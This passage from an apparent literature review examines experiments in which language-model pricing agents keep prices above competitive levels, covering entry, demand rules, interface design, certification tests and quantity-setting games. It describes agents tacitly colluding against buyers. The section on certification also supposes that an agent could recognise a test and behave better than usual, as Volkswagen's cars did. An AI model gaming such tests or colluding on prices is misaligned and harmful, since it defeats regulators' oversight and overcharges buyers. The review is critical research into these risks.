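A third seller changes the benchmarks, so Garra recalculated them. For two strategic sellers facing this entrant, the one-shot Nash price is 1.39 and the price that maximizes their joint profit is 1.56. The P1 price fell by 0.41, much more than the 0.08 fall in the Nash price can explain.

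The result for P2 is less striking than its index suggests. P2 sellers charged 0.075 less than the Nash price without an entrant and 0.099 less with one. The index fell from −0.17 to −0.57 mainly because the two benchmarks were much closer together with an entrant.

Garra stresses that the entrant is not an aggressive undercutter, since its prices centre on the old Nash price. But if the other two sellers charged 1.73, an entrant at 1.47 would attract 54 percent of potential buyers, and it would never raise its price in response to theirs, so the treatment resembles a market with one permanent seller that never colludes. Prices settled at 2.00 in Keppo and colleagues' markets with three patient language-model sellers. The models and prompts differed, but the contrast suggests that a newcomer's behaviour affects prices more than its presence does.

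The agents priced lower than they needed to. At the average P1 price each earned about 12.4, compared with 13.9 at the new Nash price. Either agent would have gained only about 0.2 a period by raising its price to 1.38 alone, so the agents had little reason, based on the record, to correct the mistake.

Garra also reports that the number of sentences mentioning a price war in the agents' written plans fell from 1,610 without treatment to 503 with the warning, 670 with damages and 160 with the entrant. But the first figure apparently comes from all 42 untreated runs, and each of the others from 14. That is about 38 per run without treatment, 36 with the warning, 48 with damages and 11 with the entrant, so only the entrant clearly reduced these mentions. Under P1 the two agents also stopped following each other's prices, as would be expected if competition between the original two sellers no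 longer mattered much.

### Agents that decide whether to enter

No published study appears to have let language-model agents decide whether to enter a market. In April 2026, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* still listed entry and exit among directions for future research on learning algorithms. Calvano and colleagues had a Q-learning seller enter and leave the market, but at random times.

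In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), "entrant" only means the seller that chooses its algorithm second. The first seller uses a learning rule that guarantees that, looking back, it could not have gained much by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. Two sellers using such rules would end up at competitive prices, but the second seller does best with an algorithm that leads both to high prices, even if that algorithm never reacts to anything. A profit-seeking newcomer therefore does not necessarily push prices down as Garra's random newcomer did.

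Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler studied exit with other learning agents in *Algorithmic Predation* (2025). They trained sellers with deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that uses neural networks. A seller that charged less than average gained customers for the next period, and one whose demand fell too low left the market for good. When sellers had different costs, they learned predatory pricing, charging low prices early to drive rivals out and raising them later. Buyers and sellers combined sometimes still gained, because the early low prices outweighed the later high ones and the less efficient firms tended to leave. But a rule removed the losing sellers rather than letting them choose whether to leave, and no new sellers could replace them.

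An experiment with real entry decisions could build on the standard duopoly:

1. Two agents play until their prices settle. After every period there is a 5 percent chance that the market closes, which gives future profits the same weight as in the entry-cost table.
2. A third agent sees the price history and the entry cost, and may enter at the start of any period. Before entering, it writes down the prices it expects afterwards.
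3. Each seller pays running costs of 10 a period out of a limited stock of cash. It may leave whenever it likes, and must leave when its cash runs out.
4. A seller that leaves recovers a fixed share of its entry cost. A share of 100 percent comes close to Baumol's contestable market, and a share of zero makes the whole cost sunk, as in Stiglitz's argument.

The researchers would recompute the cutoffs with running costs included and choose entry costs that fall between those cutoffs. An agent that entered at a cost worth paying only if all three sellers colluded would be either expecting collusion or miscalculating, and its written forecast would help the researchers tell which. In half the runs, the incumbents' prompts should mention the potential entrant. If those incumbents charged less than the others before anyone entered, the threat of entry alone would have lowered prices, as the threat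 of entry by Southwest did.

Some runs should allow exit but not entry, because theory makes the surprising prediction that possible entry can make collusion easier. Wiseman, in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, shows that if firms can go bankrupt and nobody can enter, patient firms may start a price war at once and continue until at most one is left. Possible entry presumably discourages such a war because the survivor could not expect to keep the market to itself.

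## Changing the demand model and the agent's interface

Almost all the experiments so far use logit demand, so a seller keeps some of its customers even when a rival undercuts it. They also give the agent much the same data format, a period-by-period record of prices and profits. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler and colleagues changed both. Agents still kept prices high under a much harsher demand rule, but the same model priced close to the competitive level when it received its data in a different form.

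### The cheapest seller takes every buyer

Under winner-takes-all demand, products are identical and every buyer chooses the seller with the lowest price. Sellers that tie split the buyers equally. In Bichler and colleagues' version, each unit costs the seller 0.10 and 1,000 buyers will each pay up to 0.36, so a price of 0.36 maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Some agents choose from a list of 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart.

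If two sellers both charge 0.36, each earns 130 a period. A seller that drops one step, to 0.347, earns 247 and leaves its rival with nothing. The cut raises its profit by 90 percent, compared with 22 percent for the best cut from the joint-profit price under logit demand. One-step cuts continue to raise the profit of the seller that makes them until both sellers charge 0.126, where each earns 13 and a seller that cut again would still earn 13. On this list, the one-shot Nash prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

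Colluding in this market is only slightly harder for a far-sighted seller than it is under logit demand. If a cut sends both sellers to 0.126 permanently, the seller that cuts gains 117 once and loses 117 in every later period. It does better to hold its price if it values the next period's profit at least half as much as this period's, compared with 39 percent under logit demand. Colluding is much harder for a seller that simply moves towards whatever has earned the most, because the smallest cut nearly doubles its profit at once.

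In theory, then, two sellers should be enough to bring prices down almost to cost. But real firms often charge well above cost, as Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*. Economists call this mismatch the Bertrand paradox.

Bichler and colleagues first rebuilt the Fish set-up with the P1 prompt and a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Over the last 100 periods of five runs, the price index averaged 0.97 in the logit duopoly and 0.88 in the winner-takes-all market, where it corresponds to a price of about 0.33. This is weak evidence that winner-takes-all demand lowered prices, because not all five of its runs fell below the range of the logit runs, and the index starts from the Nash price under logit demand but from unit cost in the winner-takes-all market.

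The prompt may have helped the agents reach a high price. It states the price above which no customer would buy, which in this market is also the joint-profit price. An obvious target makes it easier for two sellers to reach the same high price without communicating. Fish and colleagues had set their ceiling well above the joint-profit price to avoid revealing it.

### Two ways to connect the same model

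The interface between the model and the market determines what data the model receives, how often it decides, and what form its answer takes. The price-posting agent in the Fish set-up reads the raw record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and names one price each period.

Calling a language model for every price is expensive, so Bichler and colleagues also built a distributional agent, which works in blocks of 25 periods:

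1. A program summarizes the last 75 periods in a table with one row for each price the seller has used. A row shows how often the seller charged that price, its average sales and profit, how much the profit varied and whether it was rising or falling. The rival's prices are missing.
2. The model reads the table, its own notes and its previous answer, and assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices.
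3. For the next 25 periods, the program draws each price at random from these probabilities.

The distributional agent makes 80 decisions in 2,000 periods, while the price-posting agent would make 2,000. At the 0.06 cents per decision that Lee measured for Claude, repricing a million products every hour would cost $600 an hour with one call per price and $24 an hour with one call per 25 prices. This saving is a strong reason to choose the block design, regardless of its effect on prices.

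In the winner-takes-all market, distributional agents competed the average price down to 0.113 in ten runs. A second version, which decided every 50 periods and used the P1 prompt, also ended at 0.113. Buyers kept 95 percent of the gains from trade with either version, compared with 15 percent when two price-posting agents competed.

The way Bichler and colleagues selected these agents may have favoured competitive ones. They chose the 25-period version from several candidates partly because each seller had little to gain by changing its price, which in this market is true only near the competitive level. They chose the 50-period version for high profits and prices, but only after removing the candidates that did worst on the same test. The low prices therefore show that a block design can be competitive, but not that a typical one would be.

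### Which part of the interface matters?

The two agents differ in the form of the answer, the data, the frequency of decisions and sometimes the prompt, so the comparison alone cannot show which difference lowered prices. Bichler and colleagues therefore started from the price-posting agent in the logit duopoly and changed the parts separately and in combination, with five runs for each variant:

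| Change to the price-posting agent | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Chooses from the list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Gives probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarized by price | 0.53 |
| Summarized and hidden | 0.31 |
| Summarized and hidden, chooses from the list | 0.34 |
| Summarized and hidden, gives probabilities | 0.24 |
| Raw history cut to 5 periods, chooses from the list | 1.13 |
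| Chooses from the list every 50 periods | 1.00 |
| Gives probabilities every 50 periods | 1.04 |
| Summarized and hidden, gives probabilities every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Changing the form of the answer or having the agent decide less often made little difference, but changing what the agent could read had a large effect. Summarizing the history lowered the index by 0.44, and hiding the rival's prices lowered it by 0.41. Doing both lowered it by 0.66, less than the sum of the two, so each change has a smaller effect once the other is in place.

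The evidence is stronger for summarizing the history than for hiding prices. Every run with a summarized history ended below the range of the unchanged agents (0.92 to 1.01), whereas the runs with hidden prices varied from about 0.25 to 0.93. The price list for the logit market runs from 1.40 to 2.00, so a seller that picked from it at random would average 1.70, which is an index of 0.50. An index near 0.5 could therefore mean that the agents had become confused. The combined variants are more convincing because random choice would not produce 0.14 or 0.31. Neither seller in those variants could have gained much by changing its price alone, as one would also expect under competition.

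Prices also fell when Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of two sellers. In the new experiment neither seller sees the other's prices, which more closely matches a rule against sharing competitors' data. Because the runs varied so much, the shared direction of the effect matters more than its size.

A summary may lower prices because it removes most of the order of events. A raw record lets the agent see that its rival cut its price in the period after the agent did, whereas a table sorted by price draws attention to how much each price has earned. When agents had raw histories and could see rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes discussed the rival in terms such as avoiding a price war or resetting the price level, compared with 3 to 6 percent when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. The notes do not prove what drove the prices, but they are consistent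 with the price data.

Prices may also have stayed high simply because sellers stopped experimenting. The unchanged agents repeated the same price in 92 percent of their last fifty decisions, while those with summaries and hidden prices kept revising theirs. Bichler and colleagues did not force a price cut, so their results don't show whether a threat of retaliation kept prices high. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

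The result for decision frequency is surprising in theory. If sellers can change their prices only every 50 periods, one that cuts its price keeps its advantage 50 times as long. In the logit duopoly, the condition for holding the joint-profit price becomes

$$\delta^{50}\ge 0.39,\quad\text{or}\quad \delta\ge 0.98.$$

A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 per period should cut its price, yet prices stayed at the joint-profit level. These agents had no stated discount factor, so they may have been patient enough to keep prices high, or they may never have calculated whether a cut would be profitable. This means that calling the model less often would not by itself make a firm's prices competitive.

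### A simple rule that imitates the distributional agent

To find out what the distributional agent was doing, Bichler and colleagues wrote a short formula that imitates it. The formula gives each price $k$ on the list a score,

$$S_k=v_k-0.018\,f_k-0.096\,\max(0,\,k-m),$$

where $v_k$ is the recent profit at that price, $f_k$ records how often it recently sold nothing, and $m$ is the position of the price that the agent has lately used most. Prices with higher scores get more probability, with a little extra for the four prices just above $m$. The formula then mixes the result with the agent's recent prices, which get a weight of 55 to 60 percent.

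When the formula replaced the language model in 70 simulated markets, its final price was off by 0.020 on average, or about one and a half steps on the list, which is close for a rule that does not describe the rival. The penalty for failed sales is nearly zero, so the downward drift comes mainly from the last term, which makes the agent less likely to charge more than it has been charging.

On this account, the agents ended at low prices because they searched cautiously. The same caution might lead an agent to charge too little when it has no rival, so a firm would want to test for that before using it. A single-seller test like the one Fish and colleagues ran on GPT-4 would be enough.

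### Competing with ordinary pricing algorithms

A seller's rivals may use older software that costs almost nothing to run and follows a fixed rule for updating prices from results. Bichler and colleagues first let seven of these "standard learners" compete in every pairing in the winner-takes-all market, for ten million periods. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended in the competitive range. The clearest exception was UCB, a rule that favours rarely tried prices. Its prices stayed near the ceiling when it played itself.

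Learners that use only their own profits, though, needed a median of about 640,000 periods to settle. At one price change an hour, that is 73 years, so the competitive outcome matters little in practice to most shops. Full-information learners also use the rival's price. Under winner-takes-all demand, a seller that knows the demand rule and the rival's price can work out what every other price would have earned. Pairs of these learners settled within 10,000 periods, or about 14 months at the same rate.

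The distributional agent exploited the slow learners, mostly by charging slightly less than they did while they were still experimenting with high prices. Against each of four of the slow learners, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, averaged over ten runs. Prices averaged between 0.142 and 0.173 near the end, so buyers did worse than when two distributional agents competed.

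Bichler and colleagues treat this advantage as a reason for firms to adopt language-model agents. Judging by their welfare figures, that reason seems to weaken once a competitor has adopted one. A standard learner earns roughly 12 to 20 a period against a distributional agent. If its owner replaced it with a second distributional agent, both would earn about 6.5. The owner would therefore earn more by keeping the standard learner, at least over 2,000 periods.

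The evidence for the price-posting agent is thinner, with one run per opponent. The table gives each seller's average profit as a percentage of what a single seller could earn:

| Opponent | Agent's share of profit | Agent's profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, learns from its own profits | 63% | 20 | 12 |
| Coin betting, full information | 29% | 16 | 38 |
| Regret matching, full information | 75% | 12 | 4 |
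| Raises its price after a sale, lowers it after none | 50% | 45 | 45 |
| Always one step below the agent's last price | 84% | 58 | 11 |

Coin betting, a full-information learner, took 71 percent of the profit. It stayed one or two steps below the agent's high price for about 200 periods, until the agent abandoned that price and both prices fell. But profit share is a poor measure of success. The agent earned more from its 29 percent against coin betting than from its 75 percent against regret matching, because the market with regret matching produced hardly any profit.

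The last two rows are perhaps the most relevant to ordinary shops, which may well have pricing rules of this kind written years ago. Against the rule that raises its price after each sale, the agent matched its rival's price from period 3, and both sellers reached the ceiling by period 21. Against the undercutting rule, the agent kept returning to the ceiling and then lowering its price before the rule did. Under logit demand, both sellers stayed close to the joint-profit price in two runs against a similar undercutting rule. A rival that always charges a little less than the agent follows the agent's price up as well as down, so the agent in effect sets both prices. Buyers can therefore end up paying close to the monopoly price even when one seller automatically undercuts the other.

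With the same model, prompt and market, changing the opponent can completely change the result. In the logit duopoly, the price-posting agent's price index was 1.04 against the undercutting rule and 0.04 against full-information regret matching.

### Mixed interfaces

Bichler and colleagues also paired a price-posting agent with one that reads summaries and gives probabilities every period. They ran each of these markets only once, for 300 periods, so the results are illustrative.

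When both agents could see each other's prices, the price-posting agent stayed at 0.36. The second agent matched that price two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step the rest of the time, and earned 66 percent of the profit. When the second agent could not see its rival's price, the market price averaged 0.26, still far above the competitive range, and that agent earned 71 percent. It could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Hiding prices had lowered the index sharply when both sellers used the same interface, but here one seller's high price was enough to raise the other's.

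As in Lee's markets, the seller that held the price up earned less than the one that followed. But the interface alone did not determine which seller took which role. With Gemini, a price-posting agent held the price up against a copy of the same model that read summaries, and earned 14 percent of the profit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and reasoning switched on, the roles reversed and the price-posting agent earned 96 percent.

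Adding sellers had no consistent effect either. Three-seller markets with both kinds of agent fell to about 0.11 or 0.12. Markets with three price-posting agents averaged 0.26, and those with four reached the ceiling and stayed there.

### A theorem about dominated prices

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* proves that a large class of pricing programs must end up at competitive prices. A price of 1.92, for example, is empirically dominated if some other price would have earned more in almost every period so far, given what the rival actually charged. In the long run, a domination-avoiding agent almost never charges an empirically dominated price.

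The proof works by elimination. Take a standard logit duopoly in which the highest price available is 2.00. The best reply to a rival at 2.00 is 1.69, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. So 1.69 earns more than any price above it, whatever the rival does, and both agents eventually abandon everything above 1.69. Once neither agent goes above 1.69, the best reply is never more than 1.57, and they abandon everything above that. The next rounds lower the limit to 1.51, 1.49 and 1.48, close to the Nash price of 1.47. The same process eliminates very low prices.

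The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both sellers are domination-avoiding.
- There are two sellers with equal costs and quality, and demand is logit.
- They choose from a finite list of prices whose range includes the Nash price.
- The game goes on indefinitely. The theorem guarantees prices within two steps of the Nash price in almost all periods eventually, but gives no date.

Several standard learners, including Exp3, are domination-avoiding. Q-learning is not, because it counts the profit it expects later as well as the profit it has just earned. The proof does not cover an agent that turns down a profitable price cut now because it expects its rival to respond later. Collusion consists of turning down such cuts, so the theorem shows that agents that cannot defer a gain cannot collude. This doesn't contradict the experiments with language models, since nothing in a language model's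 design makes it domination-avoiding, and the price-posting agent clearly wasn't.

The assumption that both sellers qualify is essential. Maiti and colleagues prove related results for winner-takes-all demand, using two measures of how much more a seller could have earned. External regret is what it would have gained by charging the best single price throughout. Swap regret is what it would have gained by picking a better replacement for each price it charged and using that replacement every time the original price occurred. Two sellers whose average swap regret shrinks to zero always end up pricing near cost. High prices can last if only external regret shrinks to zero for one or both sellers. With three or more sellers, two whose average swap regret shrinks to zero are enough to bring the price down.

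A firm therefore can't protect buyers just by choosing a well-behaved algorithm, because the outcome for buyers also depends on what its competitor runs, as it did in the experiments.

### Demand features that few experiments include

Both demand rules in this section leave out much of ordinary retailing. Bichler and colleagues list inventory, search, differences between consumers, sellers with many products, platforms, and sellers that change prices at different times. Some of these features would change the competitive benchmark, so an experimenter who kept the old benchmark would misread the results.

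For example, suppose stock limits let each seller in the winner-takes-all market supply only 600 of the 1,000 buyers. If one charges very little, the other can still sell to the remaining 400 at 0.36 and make a profit of 104. No seller would then go below 0.273, the price at which selling all 600 units yields the same profit. Normal competition would therefore produce prices well above cost, with an index of at least 0.67 on the present scale.

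**Many products.** A seller that owns several similar products loses less by raising the price of one, because some buyers switch to its other products. With four products in the logit market, the Nash price is 1.33 when four sellers own one each and about 1.49 when two sellers own two each. Measured against the four-seller benchmark, the two-seller market would have a price index of 0.21 even without collusion.

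**Search ranking.** Shoppers on a website mostly see what the site shows them first. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models a market in which sellers bid for a sponsored position and some buyers look only at the product in that position. The winning seller can charge those buyers more because it has no rival for them. Sellers could also collude by bidding less, which would cut their costs instead of raising their prices. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models an AI shopping agent that chooses among six products, where the platform controls the ranking and the sellers control the descriptions. A site that sends most shoppers to the cheapest offer would bring demand closer to winner-takes-all.

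**Demand that changes over time** affects the incentive to collude and the ability to learn. If twice as many buyers as usual arrive in one period, a price cut then gains twice as much, while the later punishment costs the same. In the logit duopoly, this raises the discount factor needed to hold the joint-profit price from 0.39 to 0.56. Fish and colleagues added much smaller demand shocks.

Noise also makes it harder to learn demand, and sellers that get demand wrong may charge too much. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers in a market with linear demand and random shocks. The Brazilian experiment's demand formula, 1400 − 200$p$ + 100$r$, shows how a wrong estimate can raise prices. If a seller ignores its rival's price $r$, and the two prices happen to move together, its sales appear to follow 1400 − 100$p$. With a unit cost of 2,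 the best price on that estimate is 8, which is the joint-profit price. If the rival's price had stayed at 6, the seller's estimate would have led it to the Nash price of 6. So hiding a rival's prices could raise prices in some markets, although it lowered them in the experiments.

### What could a certificate cover?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that AI reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before making decisions that affect markets. Competition law relies on evidence of an agreement or an intention to collude. The paper argues that neither the firm's prompt nor the agent's written reasoning reliably provides this evidence, so the test should examine how the agent behaves in simulated markets.

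It proposes that the test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass the test. Examiners should judge the agent by its prices and profits, and should require sensible prices near the Nash level, because an agent can keep its profits low by charging far too much. The agent should face copies of itself as well as opponents known to be collusive or competitive. The certificate should apply to a fixed prompt template, and further training or extra instructions would void it.

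The standard game already has stable competitors, repeated contact and predictable demand in an extreme form, all of which help sellers coordinate. A real market is likely to have less of this stability. The paper cites the same three features of real markets to answer the objection that simulated markets are unrealistic, arguing that simple markets probably understate collusion, but these features don't support that conclusion.

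Bichler and colleagues agree that agents need behavioural tests, but they got price indices from 0.14 to 1.13 with one model and one prompt (P1) by changing how the model received data and gave its answers. A certificate for the model, or for the model and its instructions, would therefore mean very little. A useful certificate would have to specify the whole system, including whether the agent sees rivals' prices, how the software summarizes the past, how often the agent decides and how far back its memory reaches.

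A large supplier could afford a test of that kind. Suppose an authority tried two settings each for rival prices, history and form of answer, and three each for decision frequency and memory, against five opponents in three kinds of market. That makes 1,080 combinations. Running each one 21 times, at the earlier estimate of about $30 for a GPT-5.2 run, would cost about $680,000. The supplier would have to pay this again for every new model snapshot.

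Even then, the firm would not control which opponents its agent met. An agent that is not shown rival prices might pass a test against its own copies and then follow a high-priced competitor upwards, as happened in the mixed market. The price-posting agent would fail the same test, yet it priced near the Nash level against full-information regret matching. Pricing agents differ in this way from most products, whose safety does not depend on what other buyers choose.

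A simulated test is more useful for rejecting agents than for approving them. If an agent reaches the joint-profit price against its own copies in a simple market, its supplier should have to explain why it would behave differently with real customers. A pass could show only that this system, with these data, priced competitively against the opponents tested. The agent might also recognize the test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The position paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, since its written reasoning might not show any.

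Examiners could also test for a condition closer to the theorem's by running the agent against many opponents and counting how often, late in each run, it charges a price when another price would have earned more in nearly every earlier period. This test measures one agent's conduct, so the result depends less on who the competitors are. Passing it would still not guarantee low prices unless the competitors passed too, and the test would penalize a seller for following a price leader, which the law generally allows.

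Bichler and colleagues recommend that firms keep logs of the model version, the prompt, the data the agent received, its memory, its price recommendations and any changes staff made. An authority could use these logs to check whether the certified system was the one setting prices. Without them, a firm could pass the test with summarized data and then switch on the feed of rivals' prices.

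## Experiments in which agents choose quantities

In the experiments discussed so far, the agents set prices. An oil producer instead decides how much to pump, and the total supply then determines the price. When sellers choose quantities at the same time, economists call it a Cournot game. Language-model agents have played Cournot games in several experiments, and most of the resulting papers report collusion. In the best-known paper, though, buyers typically paid less than the one-shot equilibrium price.

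### A worked example

Suppose two sellers make an identical product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. A seller that produces $q$ while its rival produces $r$ earns $(90-q-r)\,q$. Producing a little more earns the margin on the extra output but lowers the price of everything the seller was already making. The two effects balance at

$$q=\frac{90-r}{2}.$$

| Outcome | Quantities | Price | Profits |
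|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 |
| Joint optimum | 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 |
| One seller deviates from the joint optimum | 33.75 and 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 and 759 |
| One seller leads, the other gives its best reply | 45 and 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 and 506 |

Collusion raises profit by only 12.5 percent here, compared with 51 percent in the standard logit duopoly, because sellers competing on quantity already earn a large margin. Collusion also requires more patience. If a deviation makes both sellers return permanently to a quantity of 30, a seller will keep to 22.5 only if it values profit next period at least 53 percent as much as profit this period, compared with 39 percent in the logit duopoly.

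The bigger difference is in how a seller responds to its rival. If the rival produces one more unit, extra output is worth less to the seller, so its best reply is to produce half a unit less. When the rival cuts its price, the best reply is to cut price too. Economists call quantities in this example strategic substitutes and prices strategic complements.

Results can reverse when sellers set quantities instead of prices. When a patient agent faced a myopic one in the logit market, it could gain by raising its price because its rival would follow, and buyers paid more than the Nash price. In the quantity game, a patient seller facing a rival that always gives its best reply gains by expanding output, because the rival cuts its own, and the price falls from 40 to 32.5. A finding that unequal patience keeps prices above the competitive level could therefore easily fail to carry over to an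 industry where sellers set quantities.

### Two sellers, two products

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, were the first to put language models in a Cournot game. They looked for market division, in which competitors split up products or territories instead of fixing prices. Two sellers could each make products A and B. The first seller's unit costs were 40 for A and 50 for B, and the second seller's were the reverse. Each could make up to 100 units in total, and the price of each product was 100 minus half the two sellers' combined output of it.

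The reported results come mainly from GPT-4o. Each run had 50 rounds, but the agents did not know this number. They saw the last 30 rounds of prices along with their own quantities, profits and market shares, and they kept the same kinds of notes as the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments. The prompt also repeated P1's phrase about keeping the goal of maximizing profit in mind.

Lin and colleagues measured specialization with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a seller's two quantities divided by their average. It is 0 for a seller that makes equal amounts of A and B and 1 for a seller that makes only one of them. In all 10 runs with these costs, specialization was well above the one-shot equilibrium level. In 8 of them, the sellers settled at about 80 units of the product they made cheaply and 5 of the other.

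The paper calls this collusion, but its demand formula gives a different picture:

| Outcome | Cheaper product | Other product | Price | Profit per seller | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0.27 |
| Joint optimum | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1 |
| Typical run | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 0.88 |
| Competition on price | 100 | 0 | just under 50 | about 1,000 | 1 |

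In the typical run, buyers paid about 9 percent less than at the one-shot equilibrium, and sellers earned no more than they would have at that equilibrium. Lin and colleagues note that the agents often produced more than a monopolist would, but they treat this as the agents failing to fully exploit their market power. At 80 units there was no market power left to exploit, since the price was already below the competitive benchmark.

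The last row shows why specialization is a poor measure of collusion. If the two sellers competed on price, each would undercut the other on the product it makes more cheaply and win all the sales of that product. Specialization would be complete, even though buyers would pay the lowest price in the table.

### Was the specialization efficient?

Some specialization saves money. At the one-shot equilibrium, for each product, the higher-cost seller makes 26.7 units, and each of those units costs 10 more than if the other seller had made it. Production costs would be lowest if each seller made only the product it can make at lower cost.

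Lin and colleagues also ran markets in which both sellers had the same cost for both products. Dividing the market then doesn't lower costs, but it could still raise prices, so collusive sellers would have a weaker reason to do it. Moving from the one-shot equilibrium to the joint optimum raises profits by 12.5 percent when costs are equal, compared with about 25 percent in the main experiment. The agents made roughly equal amounts of A and B, so the specialization in the main experiment seems to have followed the cost advantage. Lin and colleagues point out that specialization with equal costs was still significantly above zero, the equilibrium value. But the measure cannot be negative, so any experimenting by the agents would put its average above zero.

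One of the runs with equal costs is better evidence of collusion. Both sellers had a cost of 50, and total output of each product appeared to settle near 50 units, the level that maximizes joint profit, instead of the equilibrium level of 66.7. That implies a price of about 75 instead of 66.7, and no cost saving explains the higher price. Lin and colleagues say this happened occasionally but don't give a frequency.

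It is less clear why each agent made 80 units of the product it could make more cheaply. If the rival makes 5 units, cutting output to the most profitable quantity, 57.5, would raise profit on that product from 1,400 to about 1,650. The agents may just have optimized poorly. They could also have been deterring their rivals, because a seller facing 80 units from its rival does best by making only 10. If so, each seller made little of the other's product because the other was making so much of it, which is closer to aggressive competition than to mutual restraint.

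Lin and colleagues also tried a price-setting version in which sellers could pay to lower their costs. One seller came to dominate both products in 7 of 10 runs, each seller took one product in 2 runs, and both sellers kept prices above equilibrium in 1 run. Market division was much rarer when agents chose prices. However, the costs and prompts also differed between the two versions, and the price-setting prompt included a suggestion that a seller losing in one product should focus on the other.

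### Later experiments

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-product game with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They rated 50 percent of 90 runs as severe collusion. So models other than GPT-4o also specialize, and the specialization was about as strong between different models as between copies of the same one.

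Their ratings have the same problem as the original measure. A run counts as severe collusion if a seller's specialization is more than two and a half times the equilibrium level, whatever the price. The typical run in Lin and colleagues' experiment would therefore count as severe even though its price was below the competitive benchmark.

In another 90 runs, the prompt banned collusion and market division. The share of severe runs fell only to 44 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5 Mini specialized more with the ban than without it. But an agent that obeyed the ban by making more of the product that costs it more to produce would have wasted money, so buyers would not necessarily want full compliance.

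The stronger evidence of high prices comes from a market with a single product. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. In nine duopoly runs of 300 periods, average prices ranged from about 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the one-shot equilibrium. Some sellers produced half their equilibrium quantity.

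These percentages depend heavily on the demand formula, which sets the price at 100 divided by the total quantity. The sellers' combined revenue is therefore always 100, however little they produce. If both halve their output, the price doubles and their production costs halve. Sellers acting together would always gain by producing even less, so there is no price that maximizes joint profit to compare the results with. In the usual Cournot model, a seller's best reply to a rival's cut in output is to produce more. Here, if the rival cuts its output from the equilibrium 50 units to 25, the best reply is to produce slightly less, about 46 units.

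Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. Their best evidence is that GPT-4 settled at the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played the best reply to GPT-4's quantity in the previous period. This is a harder test than pricing as the only seller, because the rival's output changes. As in the price games, though, two language models that learn together could still mislead each other by changing strategy at the same time.

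They also calculated that the market would return to equilibrium in about three rounds if both sellers switched to best replies. The calculation uses the demand formula, which GPT-4 never saw, so it shows little about what GPT-4 could have worked out. They did not make one seller produce more and observe how the other responded.

With five sellers of unequal size, prices were still 12 to 32 percent above equilibrium in three runs, whereas people in comparable quantity-setting experiments did not collude in markets that large. The four largest sellers restricted their output. The smallest, with 5 percent of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and at times earned over twice its equilibrium profit, much like the sellers in Lee's markets that charged slightly less than the price leader and earned more. When a best-reply program replaced the two largest sellers, the price fell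 almost to the equilibrium level.

### How much does the wording matter?

Jain and Kiran, two software engineers, expect firms to write prompts in operational language. They tested such prompts in a Cournot market with two products and two sellers, both played by Google's Gemini. The competitive prompt told each seller to "dominate the market", use aggressive tactics and take market share from its rival. The neutral prompt asked each seller to "optimize production quantities" and aim for operational efficiency.

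Each seller had taken over one product after two rounds under the neutral prompt, while the sellers took five rounds to specialize even partially under the competitive prompt. Jain and Kiran conclude that language about efficiency can speed up collusion, perhaps because it makes dividing the market look like the obvious solution.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper describes a single set of ten rounds for each prompt, so a gap of three rounds could be chance. It does not report costs, quantities or prices, so readers cannot tell whether the split saved money or whether buyers paid more. The two prompts also set different goals. An agent told to capture market share has a reason to stay in both products, so its slower specialization may only show that it followed instructions.

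A fairer test would give both sellers the same costs for both products, so that dividing the market would not lower their costs. It would use several paraphrases of each prompt, run each about 20 times and compare prices. If neutral wording still led the sellers to divide the market faster and charge higher prices, regulators would have good reason to look beyond explicit instructions to collude when they read firms' prompts.

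In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) varied the time horizon stated in the prompt. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave the agents the profit formula. Agents told to maximize profit for "THIS round only" went to the one-shot equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total over all rounds changed their quantities slowly, and the outcome depended on their starting quantities. A third prompt, which the paper prints for a related bidding game, explained how everyone gains from restraint and told the agent to signal cooperation, match it and punish anyone who exploited it. Agents with that prompt reached the joint optimum, largely by following its instructions.

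In one of their Cournot runs, the researchers forced an agent to deviate, which most studies in this literature don't do. The market is the worked example with every quantity divided by six, so the figures here are multiplied by six to match. Both agents began at 30 and had cut output to 22.5 by round 5. The researchers then raised one agent's output to 33.75. The other responded with 30, though its best reply for that round would have been 28.1.

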